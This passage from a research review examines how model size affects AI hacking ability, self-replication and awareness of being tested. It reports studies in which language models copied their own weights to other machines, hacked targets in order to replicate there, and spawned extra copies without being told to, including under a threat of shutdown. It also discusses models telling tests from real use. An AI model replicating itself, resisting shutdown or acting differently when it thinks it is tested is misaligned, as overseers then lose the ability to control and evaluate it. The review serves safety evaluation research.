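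Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come closest to a matched pair in these tests, because Anthropic sells them as different tiers of one generation. But their sizes are unpublished, so tier is only a proxy for size, and Opus 4.5 came out about two months later. AISI charted their progress but gave no step counts for them in the text. A direct test of size would also need to include the smaller tiers of a generation, such as Anthropic's Haiku or OpenAI's mini models, and give every model the same budget and number of attempts.

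AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) shows the difference between single tasks and a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, did about as well as the closed model Opus 4.5 on 70 single hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. On the 32-step attack, with ten runs, it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, another closed model. AISI cautions that it has few simulated networks, and that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Either way, a small model that matches a larger one on single tasks may not match it on a whole attack.

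Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. These tasks take human experts at least eight hours, but they can no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from a more capable model. The simulated networks could still do so in May, but they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

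### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

Anthropic initially released Mythos Preview only to a group of important industry partners, so that they could secure their systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two of its main examples were a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which the model also exploited on its own, and a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. If small models that anyone can download could do the same, defenders would have much less time than Anthropic hoped.

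In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that small models can do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. He founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for this, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, explained where the function's input came from, and asked for an assessment in a single message. All eight models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b. On the OpenBSD flaw, only gpt-oss-120b explained the whole problem. The smaller gpt-oss-20b missed it, and Qwen3 32B called the code safe.

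These models had a lot of help. Fort acknowledges that he often gave them hints about what to consider, and that his results are an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Semgrep, a security company that sells code-scanning tools, tested how much the help mattered. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models eight attempts at each flaw, first with the whole file and then with just the relevant function.

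| What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | best result: GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 attempts | best result: Qwen 3.6-plus partly right in 1 of 8 |
| One function (Semgrep) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly right in 8 of 8 | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 of 8, partly right in 7 |
| One function with context, often with hints (Fort) | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |

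"Partly right" means that the model's main finding identified the correct function and at least part of the cause. When the search was narrowed from a file to a function, Opus 4.6 went from never having a correct main finding to having one every time. Semgrep's results undermine the idea that a cheap model can find what Mythos Preview found simply by reading the code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the sceptics' arguments, points out that people often cited Fort's study for this claim, which is stronger than the one he made. Semgrep's results don't show that large models are better at this task than small ones, since most of the models it tested were flagships and the open-weight Qwen 3.6-plus did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD function.

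**False alarms.** After publication, a reader told Fort that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the maintainers had fixed it. Fort ran both versions three times. The larger gpt-oss model got every answer right. The smaller one reported a vulnerability all six times. A simple way to score this is

detection rate − false-alarm rate,

which is 1 − 0 = 1 for gpt-oss-120b and 1 − 1 = 0 for gpt-oss-20b. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also score 0. The smaller model did describe the real flaw correctly in the original code, so it did more than guess. But its verdict alone is no use for telling dangerous code from safe code. The test that all eight models passed had hidden this difference between the siblings.

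Fort also reports something close to inverse scaling, with small models doing better than large ones, on a short piece of harmless code that resembles a common type of flaw. That pattern comes mostly from comparing models from different developers. Among models from the same developer, only gpt-oss clearly showed it, with the 20b model right and the 120b model wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three attempts, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in all three. In Fort's detailed results, Opus got a better grade than Sonnet in each of the Claude 4, 4.5 and 4.6 generations. Most of these models had one attempt, and several grades were "borderline", so the evidence for or against inverse scaling is weak.

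**Scanning without hand-picked code.** Fort, in *System Over Model*, responded to the criticism about help with a simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model first writes a short briefing on the file, then looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Nobody selects the function in advance, although the prompts focus on common memory errors in the C programming language, the category to which the FreeBSD flaw belongs. Two families had members of different sizes or tiers:

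| Model | Mythos FreeBSD flaw found | Fixed version correctly ignored | New FreeBSD flaw found | OpenSSL flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

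OpenAI has not published the sizes of the GPT-5.4 tiers. No larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on any of the four tests. Across the three flaws, full GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 9 runs and nano in 5 of 9. If the two were equally capable, nano would have all four failures only about 4% of the time. The gpt-oss models succeeded in 7 of 9 and 9 of 10 runs, which is too close to show a difference in capability.

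The smaller gpt-oss model no longer raised false alarms on the fixed code, which suggests that the repeated reviews corrected much of its earlier weakness. But three correct answers are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63%, and in a large codebase even a tiny rate matters. If 10 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw and a model finds two thirds of them, a 1% false-alarm rate on the other files would produce about 350 false reports alongside 7 real ones. A 0.1% rate would produce about 35 false reports. A larger model in the same family could therefore be far more useful because of a difference in false-alarm rate that three runs cannot detect.

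Fort used GPT-5.4 nano to scan the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The model went through about 35,000 files in ten hours and reported hundreds of possible flaws. Fort then examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. A cheap model can therefore help to find new flaws, but in this case Fort and the coding assistants still had to check its reports. Fort also says that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found.

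Critics also objected, in a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, that the scanner had rediscovered the simpler FreeBSD flaw but not the harder one in OpenBSD. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* independently tested the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run complicated that conclusion.

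Other work supports Fort's general point that the surrounding system matters. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes new vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, and attributes much of the success to the workflow that directed the models. However, none of these models is small by the standards of this dispute.

Building a working attack may depend more on the model than finding a flaw does. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks concerned Anthropic most. Fort asked the models he tested how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and gave gpt-oss-120b an A for its answer and gpt-oss-20b a B. None of the models came up with Mythos Preview's method, and he did not test whether their alternatives would work. Fort accepts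 that building attacks may depend more on the most advanced models.

Neither Fort nor Semgrep tested Mythos Preview, so their results don't show how far it leads a small model that has the same tools and hints. Some indirect evidence suggests that something changed in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. Access to small models cannot fully explain this increase, because the gpt-oss models were already available in 2025. But many more people may also have been scanning code in those months, using better software around the models.

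## Self-replication tasks across model sizes

None of the Gemini and Gemma models that Google tested completed a self-proliferation task unaided, so they differed only in how many milestones they reached. Later studies tested only self-replication, the part in which a model copies itself. Many open models can do this, including some that run on a personal computer, so researchers can compare complete successes at different sizes.

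### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 models for self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The models came from nine families and had 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. The researchers chose open models because a model that runs only on its developer's servers can't copy its own weights, the files that hold its parameters.

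Each model worked inside an agent program that let it run commands on a computer. The researchers told it to copy itself to a second machine and supplied the credentials, but did not explain how. They defined four milestones: getting access to the second machine, transferring the files, starting the model there, and starting the agent program around it. An attempt succeeded if the copy was running and responded to messages.

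Every model had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. (Two later passages in the paper say nine.) These are the results for two families:

| Model | Parameters | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.8 billion | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.8 billion | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.7 billion | at least 7 | lower limit at least 35% |
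| Mistral Nemo | 12.2 billion | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 7 | 35% to 93% |

The entry for Qwen2.5 72B is based on the researchers' remark that it had the highest success rate of all. In their earlier study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. That task was easier, because the copy ran on the same machine as the original. The two models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference, though chance might. In three of its attempts, Llama failed to identify what a copy of itself would need.

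Pan and colleagues also write that the success rate rises from 10% to 70% as models grow from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. The 10% can't be the result for Qwen2.5 14B, which succeeded 30% of the time. The only other model of about 14 billion parameters in the study is Microsoft's Phi-4, and the only ones with 123 billion are two versions of Mistral Large. Pan and colleagues therefore seem to be comparing models that come from two developers and differ in much more than size.

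The comparison within the Mistral family is better evidence. If Nemo and Large were equally capable, there would be only about a 0.2% chance that all seven successes came from Large. Some of the gap may still come from training, since Large came out four months after Nemo.

### How much ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table come from asking which true success rates would make the observed result very unlikely. For 3 successes in 10, the upper limit U is the rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer:

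Σ C(10, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(10 − i) = 0.025, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of ten. The solution is U ≈ 0.65. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, about 0.07. Seven successes are the same as three failures, so the interval for 7 in 10 is the mirror image, 35% to 93%.

The success rate rises from 30% for Qwen2.5 14B to 70% for Qwen2.5 32B, but their intervals overlap between 35% and 65%. If the two models were equally capable, the larger one would still lead by at least four successes about 9% of the time. The rise is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the 32B model is better at this task.

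A slightly larger study could have settled the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between p₁ and p₂, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts per model. For 30% against 70%, that is 21 attempts. For 70% against 80% it is about 290, so ten attempts say almost nothing about whether Qwen2.5 improves further between 32B and 72B.

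The time limits also favoured larger models. Pan and colleagues stopped most models after 40 minutes but gave the largest ones two hours, mainly because their files take longer to transfer. The paper gives the cut-off as 30 billion parameters in one place and 70 billion in another. If 30 billion is right, Qwen2.5 32B had three times as long as the 14B model, and some of its extra successes could come from more time to recover from mistakes.

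### General ability and size

Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.694. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line relationship with general ability accounts for 48% of the variation in success rates. With only 32 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.84, which would put that share between 21% and 70%.

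Pan and colleagues give no matching correlation for size, so their results don't show which of the two is the better predictor. They report that, within the same family, larger and newer models reached more milestones. Llama 3.3 70B reached 32% more milestones than Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, and 371% more than Llama 3.1 8B. Within the 3.1 generation, the 70B model therefore reached about 3.6 times as many milestones as the 8B model (4.71 / 1.32). In this family, a ninefold difference in size came with a much larger gain than five months of further development, although the 8B model also had less time.

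The comparison between the two Llama 70B models shows that general ability provides some information that size doesn't. But Kearns's analysis of benchmark scores suggested that a general score is partly a proxy for size, so the 48% probably includes some of the effect of size.

The researchers also report that no model with a LiveBench score below 39 succeeded. This threshold may be partly a floor effect. Mistral Nemo, for example, failed all ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Some models below the threshold might therefore have succeeded occasionally with more attempts.

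### The cost of size in copying

Larger models seem to be better at planning and at getting past obstacles. Mistral Large overcame about twice as large a share of the obstacles it met as Mistral Nemo did. But a larger model also has more to copy, and its copy needs a more powerful machine. The size of the weights in gigabytes is roughly

parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

Models commonly use 16 bits per parameter, and compression can reduce that to 4 with some loss of quality. The copying times below assume a steady connection of one gigabit per second:

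| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Time to copy | Weights at 4 bits | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30 GB | 4 minutes | 7 GB | 1 minute |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 GB | 9 minutes | 16 GB | 2 minutes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 145 GB | 19 minutes | 36 GB | 5 minutes |
| Mistral Large | 246 GB | 33 minutes | 62 GB | 8 minutes |

The second machine in the 2025 study had one GPU with 80 GB of memory, which is too little for the two largest models at 16 bits. At least one successful run of Mistral Large appears, from its file name, to have used a compressed version. Compression can make a larger model take up less space than a smaller one, as with Qwen2.5 72B at 4 bits and the 32B model at 16 bits. In their first study, Pan and colleagues ran compressed versions of both models on mid-range GPUs. They needed a machine with eight data-centre GPUs to run an original and its copy at full precision.

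A model that succeeds less often could therefore still spread further than the most capable model in its family. If the number of copies is proportional to the success rate times the number of machines that can run the model, Qwen2.5 14B at 30% would match the 32B model at 70% if 2.3 times as many machines could run the 14B model (0.7 / 0.3). Both success rates are very uncertain, and nobody has counted the machines that a model could reach.

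In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that size is currently a safeguard, because a large model needs so much computing power that it would be easy to detect if it tried to spread covertly. He notes that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

He also tested a form of replication that avoids copying the weights. The model writes a program that trains a very small new model, which must then reproduce the program. Five of nine flagship models wrote a version whose offspring could reproduce in turn, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of 18 models he ran on local hardware did, though some had as many as 30 billion parameters. Those 18 were all compressed, and he gave several of the larger ones only one conversation, so the difference could come from the set-up as well as from size. The offspring could only reproduce, so a flagship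 model that replicated this way would pass on almost none of its abilities.

### Access, resources and elicitation

The main objection to the Fudan results is that the researchers provided the hardest parts. The agent started with its own weights, the scripts for running them, and permission to use a machine with a powerful GPU. A model trying to escape its developer's control would have to find such a machine, pay for it or break into it, and then avoid notice while it transferred many gigabytes.

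Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources is a separate ability from replication, that people increasingly give agents access to other computers, and that an agent could also find credentials by accident. These are reasonable grounds for testing the copying separately, but a 70% success rate then covers only the last part of an escape.

They also believe that inadequate elicitation explains why Google and OpenAI had reported much weaker results for models that rank higher on public leaderboards. Their own agent program made the model plan three steps ahead and split its reasoning into explicit parts, such as what was still missing and what it had learned so far. The companies had not published enough about their agent programs for anyone to check this explanation.

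Elicitation may well account for part of the difference, but the tasks differed too. Google and OpenAI asked their models to set up a different model, Mistral 7B, while the Fudan agents could find everything they needed in their own project folder. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same model on both tasks with both agent programs.

### Component tasks

RepliBench, a benchmark from AISI, covers some of what the Fudan study left out. It divides replication into four stages, which are obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

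The models were best at the early stages, such as buying computing power, and weaker at replicating and persisting. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several in sequence without being detected. If the stages were independent, a model that succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time would get through all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4).

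Other summaries of RepliBench can sound more alarming because they count differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families by a measure called pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance r, a score of 50% requires only

1 − (1 − r)^10 = 0.5, so r ≈ 0.067,

or about one success in 15 attempts.

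AISI doesn't publish the sizes of the models behind this trend. The rise could reflect larger models, better training, better agent programs or all of these, so it shows how fast the abilities improved but not how much model size contributed.

### Replication after a break-in

A study from Palisade Research answers part of the objection about access. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, required the agent to break into the second machine before copying itself there. Four of the models they tested were open Qwen models:

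| Model | Active parameters | Took control of the target | Working copy | GPUs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 10 billion | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3 billion | 36% | 0 of 25 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 3 billion | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) | 1 |

The two Qwen3.5 models belong to the same family, and the larger one produced all nine working copies. If they were equally capable, this would happen about 1.6% of the time. However, the larger model ran in a different agent program, so part of its lead could come from elicitation.

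The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This matters mostly for Qwen3.5 122B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs. If refusals counted as failures, its success rate would be 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense for a test of ability, but the remaining runs may not be typical, because the prompt varied and some versions may have caused more refusals than others.

In the Qwen3.6 generation, the model with fewer total parameters did better. The 27B model produced a working copy 20 percentage points more often than the 35B (margin of error about 18 points), using the same agent program and type of GPU. This order makes more sense when comparing active parameters, because the 35B is a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, while the 27B appears to be dense. One pair can't establish that active parameters matter more for this task, but it shows that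 which model counts as larger can depend on whether total or active parameters are compared.

The 35B model took control of the target more often than the 27B, so a test of hacking alone would have ranked it higher. But only about 16% of the 35B's successful break-ins led to a working copy, compared with 57% of the 27B's, which gave the 27B the advantage overall.

Newer training also made a difference at a fixed size. The share of runs in which the 35B model took control rose from 36% in Qwen3.5 to 81% in Qwen3.6, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The rise in working copies from none to four is less certain, since all four would come from the newer model about 9% of the time even if both models were equally likely to make one.

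Air and colleagues also tested closed models, which had to install Qwen3.5 122B on the target because they can't copy their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, the same rate as Qwen3.6 27B. These results add little to the comparison of sizes, because the closed models' sizes are undisclosed and installing another model isn't quite self-replication. But they show that a 27-billion-parameter model can match a leading company's model from the same period on most of the steps involved.

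In a longer demonstration, Qwen3.6 27B spread from one machine to three others in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But each target had a single, easily exploited weakness and no defences. The researchers had also made sure each target had a data-centre GPU. Few ordinary web servers have one, and the larger the model, the fewer machines can run it.

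### Models that nobody told to replicate

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, also compared sibling models, but they measured a mixture of ability and tendency. Their agents managed an online service on a group of computers and could start additional copies of themselves. Nobody told them to do so. In one setting the service became overloaded, and in the other an automated process gradually shut down its copies. These are the attempts, out of ten, in which the model started at least one new copy:

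| Model | Overload | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 or 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10 | 10 |

(Qwen3 8B had ten attempts with its reasoning mode on and ten with it off.)

Within each family and generation, larger models scored at least as high as smaller ones, and several gaps are too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues describe a strong correlation between size and both replication and risk in the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. Size predicted replication poorly across generations. Qwen3 8B replicated more often than Qwen2.5 32B in both settings, with a quarter as many parameters.

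The results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that these figures don't measure ability alone. It never replicated under overload, while Llama 3.1 70B did so seven times, but Llama 3.3 replicated more often under threat of shutdown. It also reached more milestones than Llama 3.1 in the Fudan study, which explicitly instructed the models to replicate. Llama 3.3 probably didn't replicate under overload because it chose another response or didn't see replication as a solution.

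Two models with the same replication rate can also behave very differently. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten overload attempts, but only Qwen made more copies than the task required, and it did so every time. Under threat of shutdown, Claude made too many copies in nine of ten attempts.

A test that makes the harmful action equally easy for every model can measure tendency separately from capability. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tools for self-proliferation and other dangerous tasks, so the models differed only in whether they used them. General capability was largely unrelated to how often a model chose the harmful tool. If that also holds for the Llama and Qwen models, self-replication rises with size in the overload and shutdown settings mostly because larger models are better at recognising that more copies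 would help and at starting them.

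## Self-reasoning and awareness of being tested across model sizes

A model that copies itself has to work out which files it needs, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes failed the Fudan team's replication test at this step. Researchers measure this kind of self-reasoning by asking a model questions about itself and its situation, giving it tasks it can complete only by using facts about itself, or looking for a signal in its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text.

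Most of the work on size concerns evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. If larger models are better at recognising tests, that could distort size comparisons in every other area.

### Questions about the model and its situation

The best-known set of questions is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one question, the model must choose whether it would be more practical for it to persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on its charm and beauty. In another category, the model must judge whether a text comes from a test or from ordinary use.

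SAD scores partly reflect general ability. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that they correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a common exam-style benchmark. Larger models in a family usually do better on such benchmarks, so they could do better on SAD without any ability specific to reasoning about themselves.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, reused some of SAD's questions in a broader test with 14,381 items. They conclude that larger and more advanced models tend to do better. Two families in their study had siblings (scores are out of 100):

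| Category | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about its own thinking | 45.4 | 43.1 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Self-awareness | 35.0 | 38.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Social awareness | 44.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Situational awareness | 61.4 | 65.6 | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| Overall | 46.6 | 48.8 | 37.8 | 44.2 |

The larger model has the higher overall score in both families, but other differences between models matter at least as much. The older Qwen2.5 7B scored 31.0 on self-awareness, more than Qwen3 235B, which has over 30 times as many parameters. In the same category, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.9 with its reasoning mode off and 56.3 with it on, while the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4.

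The categories are also very broad. Self-awareness includes whether a model names the same favourite flower each time, and situational awareness includes planning how to stack toy blocks. Only one of the 15 skills, judging whether a text comes from training, testing or ordinary use, is evaluation awareness. The paper's overall scores are also inconsistent, ranging from 37.8 to 61.2 in the detailed table but from 45.8 to 66.1 in the main text, so small differences in score deserve little weight.

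Accuracy on questions that ask only about testing does not generally rise with model size. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) gave 11 open models 400 prompts from SAD, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use, and asked them to classify each one. Gemma 2's accuracy fell with size, from 77% at 2B to 61% at 9B and 51% at 27B. Qwen2.5 ranged from 48% to 62% across six sizes, without a steady trend. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the largest Gemma may have had some ability to recognise tests but scored near chance because it strongly favoured one answer.

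Manek used a single wording of the question, which could also affect the ranking. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 20 questions for telling tests from real use. They found that questions that work well for one model can be nearly useless for another, so they chose the best combination of up to five questions for each of 12 models. The models then judged 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use.

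The study scores models by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 belongs to an older generation than Opus 4.6, so the gap could come from newer training as well as from size. Within the 4.6 generation, Sonnet scored almost the same as Opus (0.88 versus 0.89), and slightly higher on a smaller set of transcripts (0.91 versus 0.90). Using the same questions for every model can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is larger than many plausible gaps between sibling models.

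### Staged tasks

A model can state a fact about itself when asked more easily than it can notice in the middle of a task that the fact matters. Google found that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra generally could not notice this without hints. In further staged tests that Phuong and colleagues ran in 2025, the models also failed the situational-awareness tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* gives this result considerable weight because it considers the tests well designed. It calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted overall and judges the capability "weakly implausible".

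Failures on self-reasoning tasks reveal little about the effect of size, because scores near zero can hide differences between models (a floor effect). To pass, a model has to notice that a fact about itself is relevant, find it out, and act on it, so it could answer most questions about itself correctly and still usually fail. Scoring each step separately at several sizes would show whether larger models in the same family come closer to succeeding.

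### How a linear probe works

Asking a model whether it is in a test is itself a hint that it is. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore looked for the distinction inside the model. They used a linear probe, which checks whether a single direction in the model's activations separates tests from ordinary use. The method works as follows:

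1. Researchers collect about 200 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, for example whether the model is aware of an ongoing evaluation, but one ends with the answer that fits a test and the other with the answer that fits ordinary use.
2. They run each text through the model and record the activations at the answer. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer the activations form a long list of numbers.
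3. For each layer, they average the lists for the test answers, average the lists for the ordinary-use answers, and subtract the second average from the first. They scale the result to length 1 and call it the probe direction, v.
4. They take a new prompt, such as one of the 400 from SAD, and compare its activations with v. The prompt's score is the average of a · v over its tokens, where a is the list of activations for one token. To calculate a · v, they multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products.
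5. They calculate the AUROC from the scores of all the prompts, repeat this for every layer, and report the best layer.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary use. The difference is (2, 0), so v is (1, 0) and a prompt's score is its first number. If three test prompts score 2.5, 2.0 and 1.1 and three ordinary prompts score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the test prompt scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

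Nguyen and colleagues tested one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on the SAD prompts, compared with 0.517 for a random direction. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so a probe with an AUROC below about 0.6 does no better than some superficial features of the text.

### The disputed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used this method on models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal follows a power law,

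signal = c × N^a,

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. If that is right, developers could forecast how strong the signal will be in models they have not yet built. Manek used the same method and found no such law:

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of the best layer | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
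| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

(A depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the direct questions, and the percentage leaves out the rest.)

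With 400 prompts, the difference between two of these AUROC scores has a margin of error of about 0.07. The drop from 3B to 7B in Qwen2.5 and the overall fall in Gemma 2 exceed this margin, but the differences among the three largest Qwen models could be chance. The margin reflects only variation from the choice of prompts. Manek had one finished model per size, so some of the irregularity could also be random variation between training runs.

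Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one of gpt-oss. The total may therefore include Qwen models that they left out of the main fit. When a family contributes only one or two sizes, a trend across families can hide irregularities within them. Manek makes this criticism, but it doesn't apply to Gemma 3, which has almost as many sizes as Qwen2.5 has in Manek's study. The trend is less well supported at the largest sizes, because only one of the ten models, Llama 3.1 70B, has more than 27 billion parameters, and it largely determines where the trend ends.

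Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out because the signal had an unusual pattern across the models' layers and other researchers had reported that Qwen models saw some benchmarks during training. Their appendix includes the Qwen results anyway, and the signal does not increase with size. The two studies have consistent results for Qwen2.5 but differ on whether to count them. Excluding a family partly because its results look anomalous tends to make the remaining trend look more regular than it is.

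Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the SAD prompts. A model that had memorised a prompt should be able to complete it from the first 60%, but the overlap between the models' completions and the real endings was low in every family, at 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model should also predict memorised prompts better than similar ones, but all 11 models predicted the SAD prompts less well. These checks can't rule out a less direct influence, such as training text that discusses how people evaluate AI, but they remove much of the reason for treating Qwen differently from the other families.

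**The metric.** Chaudhary and colleagues measure the signal as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5,

signal = |AUROC − 0.5|,

so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as 0.7. This is reasonable in principle, because a probe that consistently ranks the prompts in reverse order still separates them. Manek reports the highest AUROC instead. Suppose a model's layers range from 0.25 to 0.65. Manek would record 0.65, while Chaudhary and colleagues would record a distance of 0.25, the same as for an AUROC of 0.75.

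*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found layers with scores below 0.5 in several models, especially in the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the decline in Gemma 2 might therefore disappear if Manek used the other metric, but checking this would require the results for every layer. The distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so a forecast that extends a rising power law must break down at some size.

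Other differences make the studies hard to compare. Manek tested Gemma 2, while Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, the two smaller models are distilled and the 27B is not, so the decline may not be an effect of size. Conversation format also affects the results. With gpt-oss-20b, the standard format gave a much stronger signal than two alternatives.

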